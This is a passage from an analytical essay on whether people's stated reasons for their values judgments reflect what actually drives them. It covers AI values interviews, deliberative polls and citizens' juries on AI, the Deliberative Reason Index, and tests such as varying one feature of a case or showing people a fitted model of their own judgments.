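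The chatbot may also find a genuine value that is unrelated to the participant's original position. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial, acknowledges in a footnote that there isn't always a value beneath a rule, and that the chatbot then tends to find "something else that really matters to the user". The card would then accurately describe something the person values without explaining the rule.

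The trial never compared the cards with participants' later choices, or even with their choices between chatbot responses. The evidence that the cards are accurate is that participants recognized themselves in them. This is a weaker standard, because a father can see himself in a card about sparking curiosity and still shout at his son over homework every evening.

People can also be more impressed by a description of their values than its accuracy warrants. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion for a month, and researchers then showed them what an AI had inferred about their values. Thirteen ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet the AI's predictions of participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire were only moderately accurate, and consistently overestimated how much people valued self-direction and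 underestimated how much they valued tradition.

### AI interviews and later behavior

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) notes that researchers have largely evaluated AI interviewers on their output, such as whether a chatbot gets more informative answers than a web form. But informative answers may not reveal the values people act on, because they can still be rationalizations.

*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) comes a little closer to a test of accuracy, though it still tests predictions of what people say they would do. Participants played a role-playing game designed to bring out their values about privacy, and a language model then predicted how they would answer ten yes-or-no questions a few days later. One question asked whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer to get half off at a café.

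*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best available test of interviews against behavior. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers and choices.

| What the model knew | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in economic games |
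|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| (The same people, two weeks later) | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The interview alone raised accuracy on the survey to 69.4%, so it captured a good deal about people's opinions. But even combined with survey answers, it did not help predict how people would behave in games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger.

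This doesn't show that the interviews missed people's operative values. They weren't designed to find out how people divide money, and the model tended to predict that participants would be more calculating than they were, so the fault may lie in its predictions. An interview about sharing might do better. Still, organizers have no comparable evidence that a 15-minute interview reveals what drives people's choices.

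### When the interviewer supplies the value

An interviewer's questions can suggest answers to participants. In the published transcript, the chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant feel more confident and more aligned with her values. She had not mentioned confidence, but she replied that it did both. She may have meant it, though it is hard to imagine her answering no.

Chatbots can change people's minds when instructed to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems moved people's views on policy 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. Their advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply, and when the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Among people who answered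 again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A values interviewer asks short questions and makes few factual claims, so these figures probably overstate the danger. A closer comparison is *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), in which 150 people discussed somebody else's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The model's instructions named no values and barred recommendations. Another 50 people instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone then wrote advice and rated, on a six-point scale, how much they resembled people described as having various values.

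The conversations shifted people's reported priorities toward personal interests, such as achievement, by 0.31 to 0.43 points relative to people who only read. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift.

A temporary shift in a participant's priorities is a bigger problem for a values card than for most uses of a chatbot, because she approves the card at the end of the conversation. Her priorities may return to normal within the hour, but the card stays in the graph. Satisfaction surveys may not reveal the shift, since Rahman and colleagues found that people's ratings of the AI did not significantly predict how far their priorities had moved.

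In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed US defense spending with chatbots that framed the same facts in pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. The chatbots persuaded people whose values matched the framing and seemed to push the others the opposite way. An interviewer would therefore struggle to get a participant to adopt a value she dislikes, as the Christian participant's objections also suggest. It could more easily get her to adopt a value she finds agreeable but would not have thought of herself.

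The stories about wisdom are a more obvious source of influence than the interview. GPT-4 writes each story to make the change from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then vote on whether it was one. In the earlier report, disagreement about direction eliminated only two of 71 possible arrows. The Meaning Alignment Institute sees this as evidence that people agree about values more than they think, but some of the agreement may come from how well the stories are told. Showing half the participants a story in which the parent moves from curiosity to discipline would help to separate agreement about values from the influence of the story.

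### The developers' replies and Full-Stack Alignment

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the stories, and suggest replacing them with real accounts of how people's values changed. The Meaning Alignment Institute also argues that the process resists manipulation because the chatbot keeps asking people about their deeper values, and because outsiders can audit how each conversation became a card. The audits are a real strength, since anyone can read the published conversation behind "Religious Adherence" and see what the card leaves out. But such an audit checks a card against what the participant said, so it can't reveal a mistake she made about herself.

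Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman have since joined a larger group to extend the idea to companies, markets and governments. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "thick models of value", which include some account of what can count as a value and how values support one another. It cites attentional policies, the items on a values card, as an example. It argues that preferences mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and that principles in plain text, including constitutions and OpenAI's Model Spec, can be taken over by slogans.

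A thick model might filter out the rule "protect my party from jokes", because most people would not recognize that kind of loyalty as a legitimate value. It would be less likely to filter out "avoid misleading people", which is a good value even when it had no influence on the person who cites it. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

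## What group discussion does to reasons

Surveys and interviews collect reasons from one person at a time. In a deliberative poll or a citizens' assembly, people also have to give their reasons to other participants, who can object. This could make the stated reasons more accurate, or only more polished.

### Why deliberative democrats ask for reasons

An ordinary vote counts preferences as they stand. Deliberative democrats think a decision also needs a justification that the losing side could accept. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) traces this idea to Jürgen Habermas, who wanted citizens to reach agreement through argument rather than pressure, and to John Rawls, who wanted political principles to rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Bernard Manin held that legitimacy comes from the process by which people form their will, not from a will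 they had beforehand. On his view, there is nothing wrong with a preference that someone constructs during discussion.

Most of these theorists expect discussion to bring judgments into line with reasons, but a skeptic would expect people to keep their judgments and learn better justifications for them. Suppose the participant who rejects only jokes about her own party joins a small group, and someone points out that she accepted the same joke about the other party's senator. She might decide to judge both jokes by the same standard. Or she might keep both verdicts and explain that only her senator faces an election next month. Her new reason is harder to refute than "could misinform", but it had no more to do with her original verdicts than the old one did.

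### What arguments do to judgments

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory gives some support to both predictions. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they proposed that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and evaluate others' attempts to persuade them. Someone who wants to win an argument has little use for points against her own side, so solitary reasoning tends to produce one-sided support for what she already thinks. But people are more critical of other people's arguments than of their own, so a group that disagrees can weed out the bad ones. (Haidt's social intuitionist model also gives other people a large role, but mainly as a source of new intuitions.)

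Mercier later tested part of this with Emmanuel Trouche and two of the choice blindness researchers, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. They then evaluated explanations presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong. This is encouraging, but the problems had right answers, and it is much harder to show someone that a chatbot's reply contains an unnecessary caveat.

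Reasons seem to have less effect on moral judgments. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Matthew Stanley and colleagues had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Reading only opposing reasons made people slightly more likely to switch than reading only supporting ones, but most people kept their original choice whatever they read. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice as better.

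That fits the skeptic's prediction, though less closely than it seems. A good dilemma has strong reasons on both sides, and people who had already considered them had no cause to switch. Participants also read the reasons without anyone to answer their objections, but Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts the most improvement when people argue face to face.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts from a 2021 deliberative poll in which 617 people from American colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 small groups. A language model coded 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal and how well they justified their position. When a group's average statement was one point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2, the group's opinion moved about 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a scale from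 0 to 10. In groups that scored one point above average for justification, the same difference in support went with a shift about 2.1 points larger.

The pattern also held for participants who said nothing about the proposal, so self-persuasion cannot fully explain it. But this poll had no control group, and the briefing materials could have changed both what people said and what they later thought. The label "justification" also overstates what was measured, because the model scored whether a statement included examples or anecdotes. The result may be evidence that stories persuade people, which would please critics of purely rational debate such as Iris Marion Young, who wanted deliberation to make room for storytelling. It does not establish that anyone followed an argument.

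### The Deliberative Reason Index

Many measures of deliberation score how people talk, such as whether they justify their positions or treat opponents with respect. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) instead used their Deliberative Reason Index to measure whether people's opinions on an issue fit together across the group.

Participants complete the same private questionnaire before and after they deliberate. They sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, from most agree to most disagree, and rank a short list of options. For example, a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, discussed a rough track through the Daintree rainforest. The considerations included whether erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs and whether the track mattered for tourism, and the options ranged from closing the track to paving it.

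The researchers then take every possible pair of participants and calculate two correlations, one between their answers on the considerations and one between their rankings of the options. If the group shares an understanding of the issue, two people who agree on most considerations should also agree on most options, and two people who disagree about the considerations should disagree about the options to a similar degree. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula, which in words is:

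> index = 1 − (2 ÷ number of pairs) × (sum of the gaps between each pair's two correlations)

Each gap counts as positive, whichever correlation is larger. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla discuss when an AI agent may spend money without asking:

| Pair | Considerations, before | Options, before | Gap | Considerations, after | Options, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
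| Ana and Carla | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The gaps add up to 1.5 before the discussion and 0.6 after it. With three pairs, the index is 1 − (2 ÷ 3) × the total gap, so it rises from 0 to 0.6. Ana and Carla still disagree about what the agent should do, but their disagreement now matches their different views of the issue more closely.

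An index of 1 means a perfect fit, and random answers give about 0. The formula allows scores below −1, although Flechtner describes the range as −1 to 1. Two people who agreed on every consideration but ranked the options in opposite orders would score −3. Real groups mostly score between 0 and 1.

The Queensland jury's index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Its 12 members had agreed on much from the start but ranked the options very differently. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this mismatch to misleading claims from both environmental and development campaigners. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied, and they estimate with a statistical model that taking part raised it by 0.113 on average. In a Swedish study, the index rose in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the questionnaires.

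Adding three recent Swiss forums to the original 19 gives similar results. The index rose significantly in 14 of the 22 and fell significantly in one, and the other seven changes could be due to chance. So discussion usually improves the fit, but organizers can't assume it will. In the original 19, groups that began with activities to build trust and agree on how to deliberate improved the most, and longer forums did no better than shorter ones. The analysis covers only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated, all in Western countries.

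### Whether rationalization could raise the index

The fit between considerations and preferences could improve in two ways. People might change their preferences to match what they think about the issue, as deliberative democrats hope. Or they might keep their preferences and change what they say about the issue. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla had kept their original rankings of what the agent should do, and their agreement on considerations had shifted to 0.2, −0.5 and 0.6 to match. Every gap would have vanished, and the index would have risen from 0 to its maximum of 1.

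Niemeyer and colleagues defend the index against a different worry, that people conform to the group. They point out that participants answer in private, that pressure to agree on options alone would lower the index, and that the fit also improves among pairs who still disagree. These are good replies about conformity, but they don't rule out that a participant privately adopts a convenient argument she heard in the discussion, or that two people on opposite sides each learn the arguments that usually go with their side.

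The simplest safeguard is to report changes in considerations and changes in preferences separately. The Queensland jury appears to pass this test because its members already agreed on many considerations and their rankings moved toward that agreement, which is the opposite of what rationalization would produce. The other forums where the index rose may not have followed the same pattern.

A rationalization that everyone shares would be harder to detect. Suppose every member of a group supports the same party, says that misinformation matters most, and ranks refusing to joke about their senator as the best option. Every pair agrees on both the considerations and the options, so the index is close to 1, even if party loyalty drives all the rankings. Party loyalty would probably not be among the considerations, and few people would admit to it if it were.

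Judging the quality of the discussion instead would be no better. Flechtner analyzed 1,980 simulated deliberations, each among five AI agents, on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well justified as human ones, but their gains on the index were small and occurred mostly on less ethically contested questions. Fluent justification is poor evidence that a reason influenced the speaker's position, as with the explanations in choice blindness experiments.

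### Reasons that suit an audience

Some people know their real reasons but give different ones because others are listening. The social theorist Jon Elster described the "civilizing force of hypocrisy" in such cases. A speaker who wants something for selfish reasons can't expect to persuade a public meeting by admitting it, so she has to argue that her proposal serves everyone. The argument will look suspicious if it matches her interests too closely, so she may have to ask for a little less than she wants. She also has to stick to the argument when it goes against her.

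An illustrator in a citizens' assembly might want chatbots to refuse to imitate living artists because she is losing work to chatbots. If she tells the group that nobody should copy an artist's style without consent, another member could point out that, by the same principle, a chatbot should be free to imitate any artist who agrees, including those who would undercut her. She could hardly object without contradicting the reason she gave, and the group would end up with a fairer rule than the ban she wanted.

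Elster's point is a good argument for public discussion, but it also means the transcript is a worse record of motives. A developer reading it would learn that the illustrator cares about consent, but not that she fears for her income. Her fear is relevant, and policymakers might want to address it directly. She may also come to believe her own argument. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people who had argued for an altered answer seemed to move further toward it.

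People may act more strategically when they have more influence over the outcome. On complex issues, Niemeyer and colleagues found smaller improvements in the index when a forum had a more direct effect on policy, though only the most and least influential forums clearly differed. In one forum, firm climate skeptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were in the room, then left once they realized they would not prevail. The group's index improved after they left, so an organizer who looked only at the score would mistake the loss of dissenters for progress.

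The private questionnaires in deliberative polls relieve some of this pressure, but they record few reasons.

### Deliberative polls on AI

Four recent deliberative polls on AI differ a good deal in how well anyone can tell whether discussion changed opinions, and why:

| Poll | Participants | Control group | Published account of why opinions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | 1,108 | Little, with more promised in later reports |
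| US poll on AI policy, October 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 | None in the project summary |
| Meta's forum on AI wearables, November 2025 | 319 in the US | Yes, but no comparison of changes | Themes and quotations from the discussions |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | None mentioned in the summaries | General themes |

The 2023 forum provides the best evidence. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, compared changes among people who deliberated in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States with changes among people who only took the two surveys. The last column below subtracts the control group's change in average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10:

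| Proposal | Country | Support before | Support after | Change in rating | Change beyond controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | US | 43.7% | 34.0% | −0.97 | −0.60 |
| The same | Brazil | 41.6% | 30.2% | −1.06 | −1.15 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | Spain | 45.9% | 61.5% | +0.90 | +0.70 |
| The same | US | 47.1% | 51.7% | +0.10 | −0.30 |

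The last row shows how a poll without a control group can mislead. Support for humanlike chatbots rose slightly among Americans who deliberated, but it rose more among those who did not, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Across 36 survey items in four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons with the control groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation clearly changed some opinions, but most did not move detectably further than they would have without it.

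Even this comparison is imperfect, because only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may have been more open to changing their minds.

Goyal and colleagues analyzed the same forum by checking whether the participant in each pair who rated a proposal higher before the event still rated it higher afterward. On the typical question, this was true of about 69% of pairs in the control group and 66% of pairs who had deliberated. So people who deliberated did not all move in the same direction, which Goyal and colleagues see as a sign of genuine reconsideration. It may be, but the difference is small, and people can reconsider because of a good argument, a new fact or a likable speaker. Goyal and colleagues could not cleanly match the forum's transcripts to its survey questions,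 so they could not test which of these was responsible.

In the survey after deliberation, 34.0% of American participants supported chatbots using past conversations without informing the user, but 74.5% supported it if the user was informed. The two proposals differ only in whether the user is informed, so informing users appears to be an operative value for many participants. Seeing similar proposals together may have made people exaggerate the difference for the sake of consistency, but the difference is still better evidence of their reasons than a participant's statement that transparency matters.

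In the forum on wearables, opposition to AI glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support fell by only about two points, and most of the change came from a drop in the share of people who were in the middle or had no opinion. For many participants, the event probably helped form a view more than it changed one.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) quotes participants in that forum who worried about recording people who "may not want to be captured". It also states that concerns about privacy and personal rights reduced support for having no rules on using AI glasses in public from 35.8% to 24.3%. The quotations show that participants raised these concerns, but not that the concerns changed anyone's rating. Participants whose ratings stayed the same may have raised them too. Stanford compared the participants with the control group only before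 the event, so some of the drop might have happened without any discussion.

The public summaries of the Industry-Wide Forum give no before-and-after figures, so readers can't tell what the discussion added. According to Meta, participants were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it with safeguards for privacy and user control. They also wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking rather than guessing from location or language. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab presents these results as informed opinion that can guide companies. The results are still useful guidance on what people want and under what conditions.

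The US poll on AI policy asked about Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people, such as in hiring or housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes control groups for both the national and the Colorado samples, which is a strength. But with 52 participants and 67 controls, the Colorado comparison can detect only large effects. If individual changes have a standard deviation of three points on a 10-point scale, the groups would have to differ by about 1.1 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Only one of the 144 comparisons in Meta's 2023 forum showed a difference that large.

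### Two citizens' juries on explainable AI

Assemblies usually publish one rationale for the whole group, so it helps when organizers also record individual votes and comments. In *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021), Sabine van der Veer and colleagues describe two citizens' juries, which are smaller versions of a citizens' assembly. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days in the United Kingdom. Jurors chose among AI systems that were more accurate or better able to explain their decisions, in four scenarios that included diagnosing strokes and screening job applicants. They voted on each scenario and could add written comments.

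Jurors favored accuracy in the medical scenarios. In the others, they valued explanations at least as much. Their reasons fit this pattern fairly well. One argument for explanations was that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, which helps a rejected job applicant much more than someone having a stroke. The votes therefore changed with the context in roughly the way the stated reasons would predict. The scenarios also differed in other ways, such as how much jurors trusted doctors and employers, so this is only modest evidence that the reasons were operative. But a single rationale for the whole jury would not have allowed even this check. (Whether a group should vote on its reasons or its conclusions is a separate problem.)

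### How the Habermas Machine writes for a group

AI can also do part of what a discussion does. In an experiment reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI helped some participants reflect on their views before they met. Discussion brought the most extreme members of each group closer together in all conditions, and most of all after AI-guided reflection. The researchers do not assume that this convergence is good, which seems right, since people can converge on a bad argument.

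*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the Habermas Machine, a system that replaces group conversation with written exchanges through a language model. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, and the model drafts several statements that might represent the group. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to choose one. Members then criticize the chosen statement in writing, the system revises it in the same way, and they vote on the result. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

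The critiques are the best part of the design, because members can object if the statement misrepresents them. Grounded Constitutional AI doesn't let annotators object when it rephrases their comments. But the design with critiques still selects drafts that people are likely to endorse, and people readily endorse reasons that had nothing to do with their judgment, as Pat does when John mentions the crowded beach.

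Suppose three people want AI agents to ask before they make large purchases. One fears the agent will misread her instructions, another suspects that companies will pay to steer what agents buy, and the third wants to protect his elderly father from scams. The system might write that agents should ask first "because people should stay in control of their money". All three would probably endorse this reason, although none of them gave it.

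If a developer relies on that reason, an agent could stop asking once a user turns on automatic approval, since the user is still in control. This might suit the woman who worries about misread instructions, because she can leave the setting off. But the setting doesn't stop companies from paying to steer purchases, and a scammer could talk the father into turning it on. The developer could see both problems in the three original opinions, so organizers should publish those opinions and the critiques with the group's statement.

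## Testing a stated reason before it becomes a rule

An organizer who publishes participants' original reasons beside the group's statement still doesn't know whether those reasons influenced anyone's judgment. Several tests can help the organizer find out before a developer writes a rule, and the simplest requires one extra question.

| Test | What participants do | Main cost | What it can miss |
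|---|---|---|---|
| Change one feature | Judge one of several versions of a case | Hundreds of people per version | Which individuals the feature influenced |
| Suppose the fact is false | Say whether their judgment would change | One extra question | Influences they don't know about |
| Predict new judgments | Judge cases they haven't seen before | Ten or more judgments per person | A wrong rule that gives the same answers |
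| Compare rule and model | Choose between their written rule and a formula fitted to their judgments | Several hours per person | Judgments that changed along the way |
| Return the draft rule | Approve, revise or reject it after seeing hard cases | A second round | Approval that people give too easily |

### Changing one feature

The definition of an operative value suggests an experiment in which organizers change one consideration, keep everything else the same, and see whether the judgment changes. They can change the feature given in a stated reason, or one they suspect matters even though nobody mentions it.

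Suppose 1,200 supporters of one party judge the joke about the senator who votes against his own bill. The organizers divide them at random into three groups of 400, and each group sees a different version:

| Version | Share who reject it |
|---|---|
| Senator from their own party, no label | 70% |
| Senator from the other party, no label | 25% |
| Senator from their own party, clear satire label | 66% |

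Most people who reject the joke write that it could misinform. If that were their operative reason, the label should have prevented many of the rejections, but it lowered the rejection rate by only four points, while changing the party lowered it by 45. With 400 people per version, each difference has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the label may have had no effect. Detecting a four-point effect reliably would take about 2,100 people per version, but 400 are enough to show that the party matters far more than the label.

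The label might also have failed because participants didn't notice it or expected people to pass the joke on without it. Organizers should therefore ask a separate group how likely readers are to mistake each version for fact. If the label doesn't change those answers, the experiment hasn't tested the stated reason.

Changing the party can have the opposite problem of altering more than the organizers intended. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans two false headlines each, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other, and told them that fact-checkers had found both false. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that suited Republicans but 64% of those that suited Democrats. Republicans wanted to remove about 34% of each kind.

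The Democrats' answers look like party loyalty, but some of them didn't believe the fact-checkers. They rated 25% of the headlines that suited their own side as accurate, compared with 11% of the others. When Appel and colleagues looked only at people who agreed that the headlines were false, the Democrats' double standard shrank slightly but remained. So part of what looked like loyalty was probably an honest mistake about the facts. (The headlines also told different stories, so this was not a pure swap.)

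Swapping the group targeted in an example sometimes reveals little or no bias. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called for punishing "those filthy animals". Different versions attacked someone for their skin color or ethnic group, their gender, or their sexual orientation. The target made very little difference to what people wanted the platform to do. But people who had said earlier in the survey that they prioritized preventing harm over free speech were markedly more likely to want the post removed or the account suspended.

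This is good evidence that people's stated values can match their judgments. But it comes from an extreme post, and a milder one would leave more room for favoritism. The earlier research that Theocharis and colleagues review is mixed. In one study, Americans were more tolerant of hateful speech from their own ideological side.

### Why different people should see different versions

The invented participant revealed her partisan bias by judging the same joke differently when it was about the other party. Many real people would notice the repetition and make their answers match.

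In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues asked 176 people whether it was acceptable to throw a dying man off an overcrowded lifeboat to save everyone else aboard. Half read about Chip Ellsworth III and half about Tyrone Payton, names chosen to suggest a white man and a Black man. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone, while more conservative participants showed no reliable difference.

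In another experiment, 38 students judged whether it was acceptable to sacrifice each of the two men to stop a trolley and save 100 musicians. Liberals who read about Tyrone first were less willing to accept either sacrifice than those who read about Chip first. Students' scores for the two versions correlated at 0.98, and every student said that race should not matter. Comparing each student's two answers would have suggested that race had no influence, although it had apparently influenced the first answer and, through it, the second.

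The evidence for bias is not strong, because the samples were small and the key results were only just statistically significant. In a study of 144 students, conservatives also showed bias, accepting civilian deaths in the Iraq War more readily when the victims were Iraqi than when they were American. But that experiment also switched which side had attacked, so it can't isolate the effect of the victims' nationality. The more useful result for survey designers is that students who saw both versions were almost perfectly consistent.

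Showing each person one version avoids this pressure to be consistent, but it gives results only for groups. In the joke experiment, suppose everyone who would reject the joke about the other party's senator would also reject it about their own. Then 45 of every 70 people who rejected the joke about their own senator did so because of his party, and the other 25 would have rejected either version. The totals don't show which comments came from which group.

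To test only the people who cite misinformation, organizers should identify them from their comments on an earlier joke, then randomly assign each of them to one version. Organizers should not compare only the people who write "could misinform" under each version, because the version can affect who writes it. They can still show everyone the other version at the end. People's answers to it would be poor evidence of what drove their first judgment but decent evidence of the standard they are prepared to defend, which is closer to an endorsed value.

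### Asking whether the fact matters

An easier test is to ask people whether they would change their judgment if the fact they cite were false. A participant who says she would reject the joke even if every reader knew it was satire has indicated that misinformation is not her only objection.

One survey put questions like this to about 1,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It covered eight moral issues, including abortion, eating meat and border controls. Most participants said they would keep their view even if a key fact were different. For example, most of those who did not consider early abortion immoral said they would not change their minds even if there were strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. But some people said they would change their view of eating meat if animals had humanlike consciousness.

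The sample was not nationally representative, and none of the questions concerned AI. The researchers also chose the facts, although they drew on what people had written in earlier versions of the survey. Someone who defends abortion because women have a right to control their own bodies has no reason to change her mind if she learns that a fetus is conscious. Keeping her view would suggest rationalization only if she had based it on the claim that a fetus is not conscious. A public-input survey can avoid this problem by quoting each participant's own reason back to her.

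Even then, the person's answer is a self-report and may be as wrong as her original reason. Uhlmann and colleagues asked the roughly 80 members of the public in their lifeboat study whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race. Of these, 92% said no, yet the man's name had affected liberals' judgments. Many of the 92% may have been right about themselves, because a minority can produce a modest average difference, but their answers don't show which of them were right.

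An answer that counts against the participant's own reason is more informative than one that supports it, because "I would change my mind" is easy to say, while "I would still object" is awkward to admit just after giving the reason. That admission does not prove that the reason was a rationalization, since the participant may have a second objection or, like the students who heard about Julie and Mark, may not believe the hypothetical.

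When a lot depends on the answer, organizers can vary the fact instead of asking about it. In the lock-picking example, half the participants could read that the instructions are easy to find online, and the other half that they are not.

### Predicting the same person's next judgments

A true account of someone's reasons should help predict what she will say about new cases. To test a stated reason, organizers write it as a rule, apply it to cases she has not seen, and compare the results with her judgments. They should do the same with a rival rule and with rules from other participants' comments, to see whether the rule from her own comment predicts her judgments any better.

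The new cases have to be ones where her stated reason and party loyalty give opposite answers, such as a labeled joke about her own senator. Suppose she judges ten such cases and follows her operative value 80% of the time. If that value is party loyalty, there is about a 97% chance that it will predict more of her judgments than her stated reason does. Ten well-chosen cases can therefore be more informative than hundreds of ordinary ones. But she may notice the pattern if all ten are political jokes, so organizers should mix them with other material.

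*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) tested people's descriptions of their own preferences in a similar way. The 37 participants, none of them programmers, imagined they had made a popular video about gun control and marked 100 comments to keep or remove. They then spent 15 minutes building a filter with each of three tools. One learned from further examples they marked, another applied rules they wrote about words and phrases, and the third gave their written description of unwanted comments to a language model.

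The descriptions caught 21 to 23 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than the other methods did, measured against each person's own 100 judgments. But as people revised their descriptions, precision (the share of removed comments that the participant had wanted removed) leveled off or fell, because people tended to add new kinds of unwanted comments instead of narrowing what they had already written. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three methods.

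This suggests that people's stated reasons may often be too broad rather than false. Someone may dislike personal attacks and still want to keep a mild insult in an otherwise useful comment. The language model may also have misunderstood some descriptions, and one participant complained of having to reword a prompt so the AI would understand it. When a rule predicts badly, organizers should have a person apply it to a few of the cases before blaming the participant.

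### Showing people a model of their own judgments

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people decide whether a written rule or a fitted formula described them better. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit that matches donated food with organizations such as food pantries and shelters. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm to recommend which organization should get each donation. Participants included its staff, donors, volunteers and people from the recipient organizations.

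Participants first made 40 to 50 choices, each between two possible recipients. For each recipient they saw facts such as travel time, local poverty rate, and how long ago it had last received a donation. The researchers then fitted a formula to each person's choices, as in policy capturing. In a later session, participants wrote a rule by assigning points to the same facts, tried it on three to five pairs, and adjusted it. Thirteen people then made another 50 to 100 choices to update their fitted formula.

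Finally, each person judged 50 new pairs and saw both models as graphs, without knowing which was which. A researcher went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 people who completed the process said the fitted formula represented them better, and the other five chose their written rule. For the 14 people with complete data, the fitted formulas predicted an average of 83% of the new choices and the written rules 78%. The fitted formula was more accurate for ten of them and the written rule for three, with one tie.

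Many of those who preferred the fitted formula had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others thought it weighed the factors with more nuance. Four of the five who preferred their written rule felt it better reflected what mattered to them and ignored what didn't. A fitted formula could, for example, favor larger organizations when the participant didn't think size should count.

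The fifth, a man from a recipient organization, chose his written rule even though it predicted 76% of his choices and the formula predicted 90%. He did so because he thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member chose the formula. Her written rule emphasized poverty and income, while her choices gave more weight to practical matters such as travel time. She liked the rule as a way to push herself beyond day-to-day operations, but decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

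These two people seem to have answered different questions. He chose the model he thought should guide decisions, while she chose the one that fit how she thought decisions had to work in practice. Organizers who use this test should ask people separately which model describes how they judged and which one they would want an AI to follow.

The procedure also changed some of the judgments it was measuring. One volunteer had sometimes favored small organizations and sometimes large ones. While writing a rule, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, then tried to follow that decision in later choices. This is a good way to help people reach a considered view, but the updated formula can't show what drove their original choices. Organizers would have to keep a separate formula based only on the first round to learn that.

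The three sessions took each person at least three hours, so a survey of 1,000 people would take at least 3,000 hours of their time. Software could do much of the researchers' work, but someone would first have to choose which features of chatbot answers to measure. If the software left out the senator's party, the formula could not reveal party loyalty, and participants might approve a flattering description of themselves.

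### Returning the draft rule

Even if a reason passes these tests, the rule a developer writes from it may go further than the participant intended. Organizers can send a draft of the rule back to participants, which OpenAI did not do, along with several cases where the rule is likely to produce an unwelcome result. Participants can then approve, revise or reject it.

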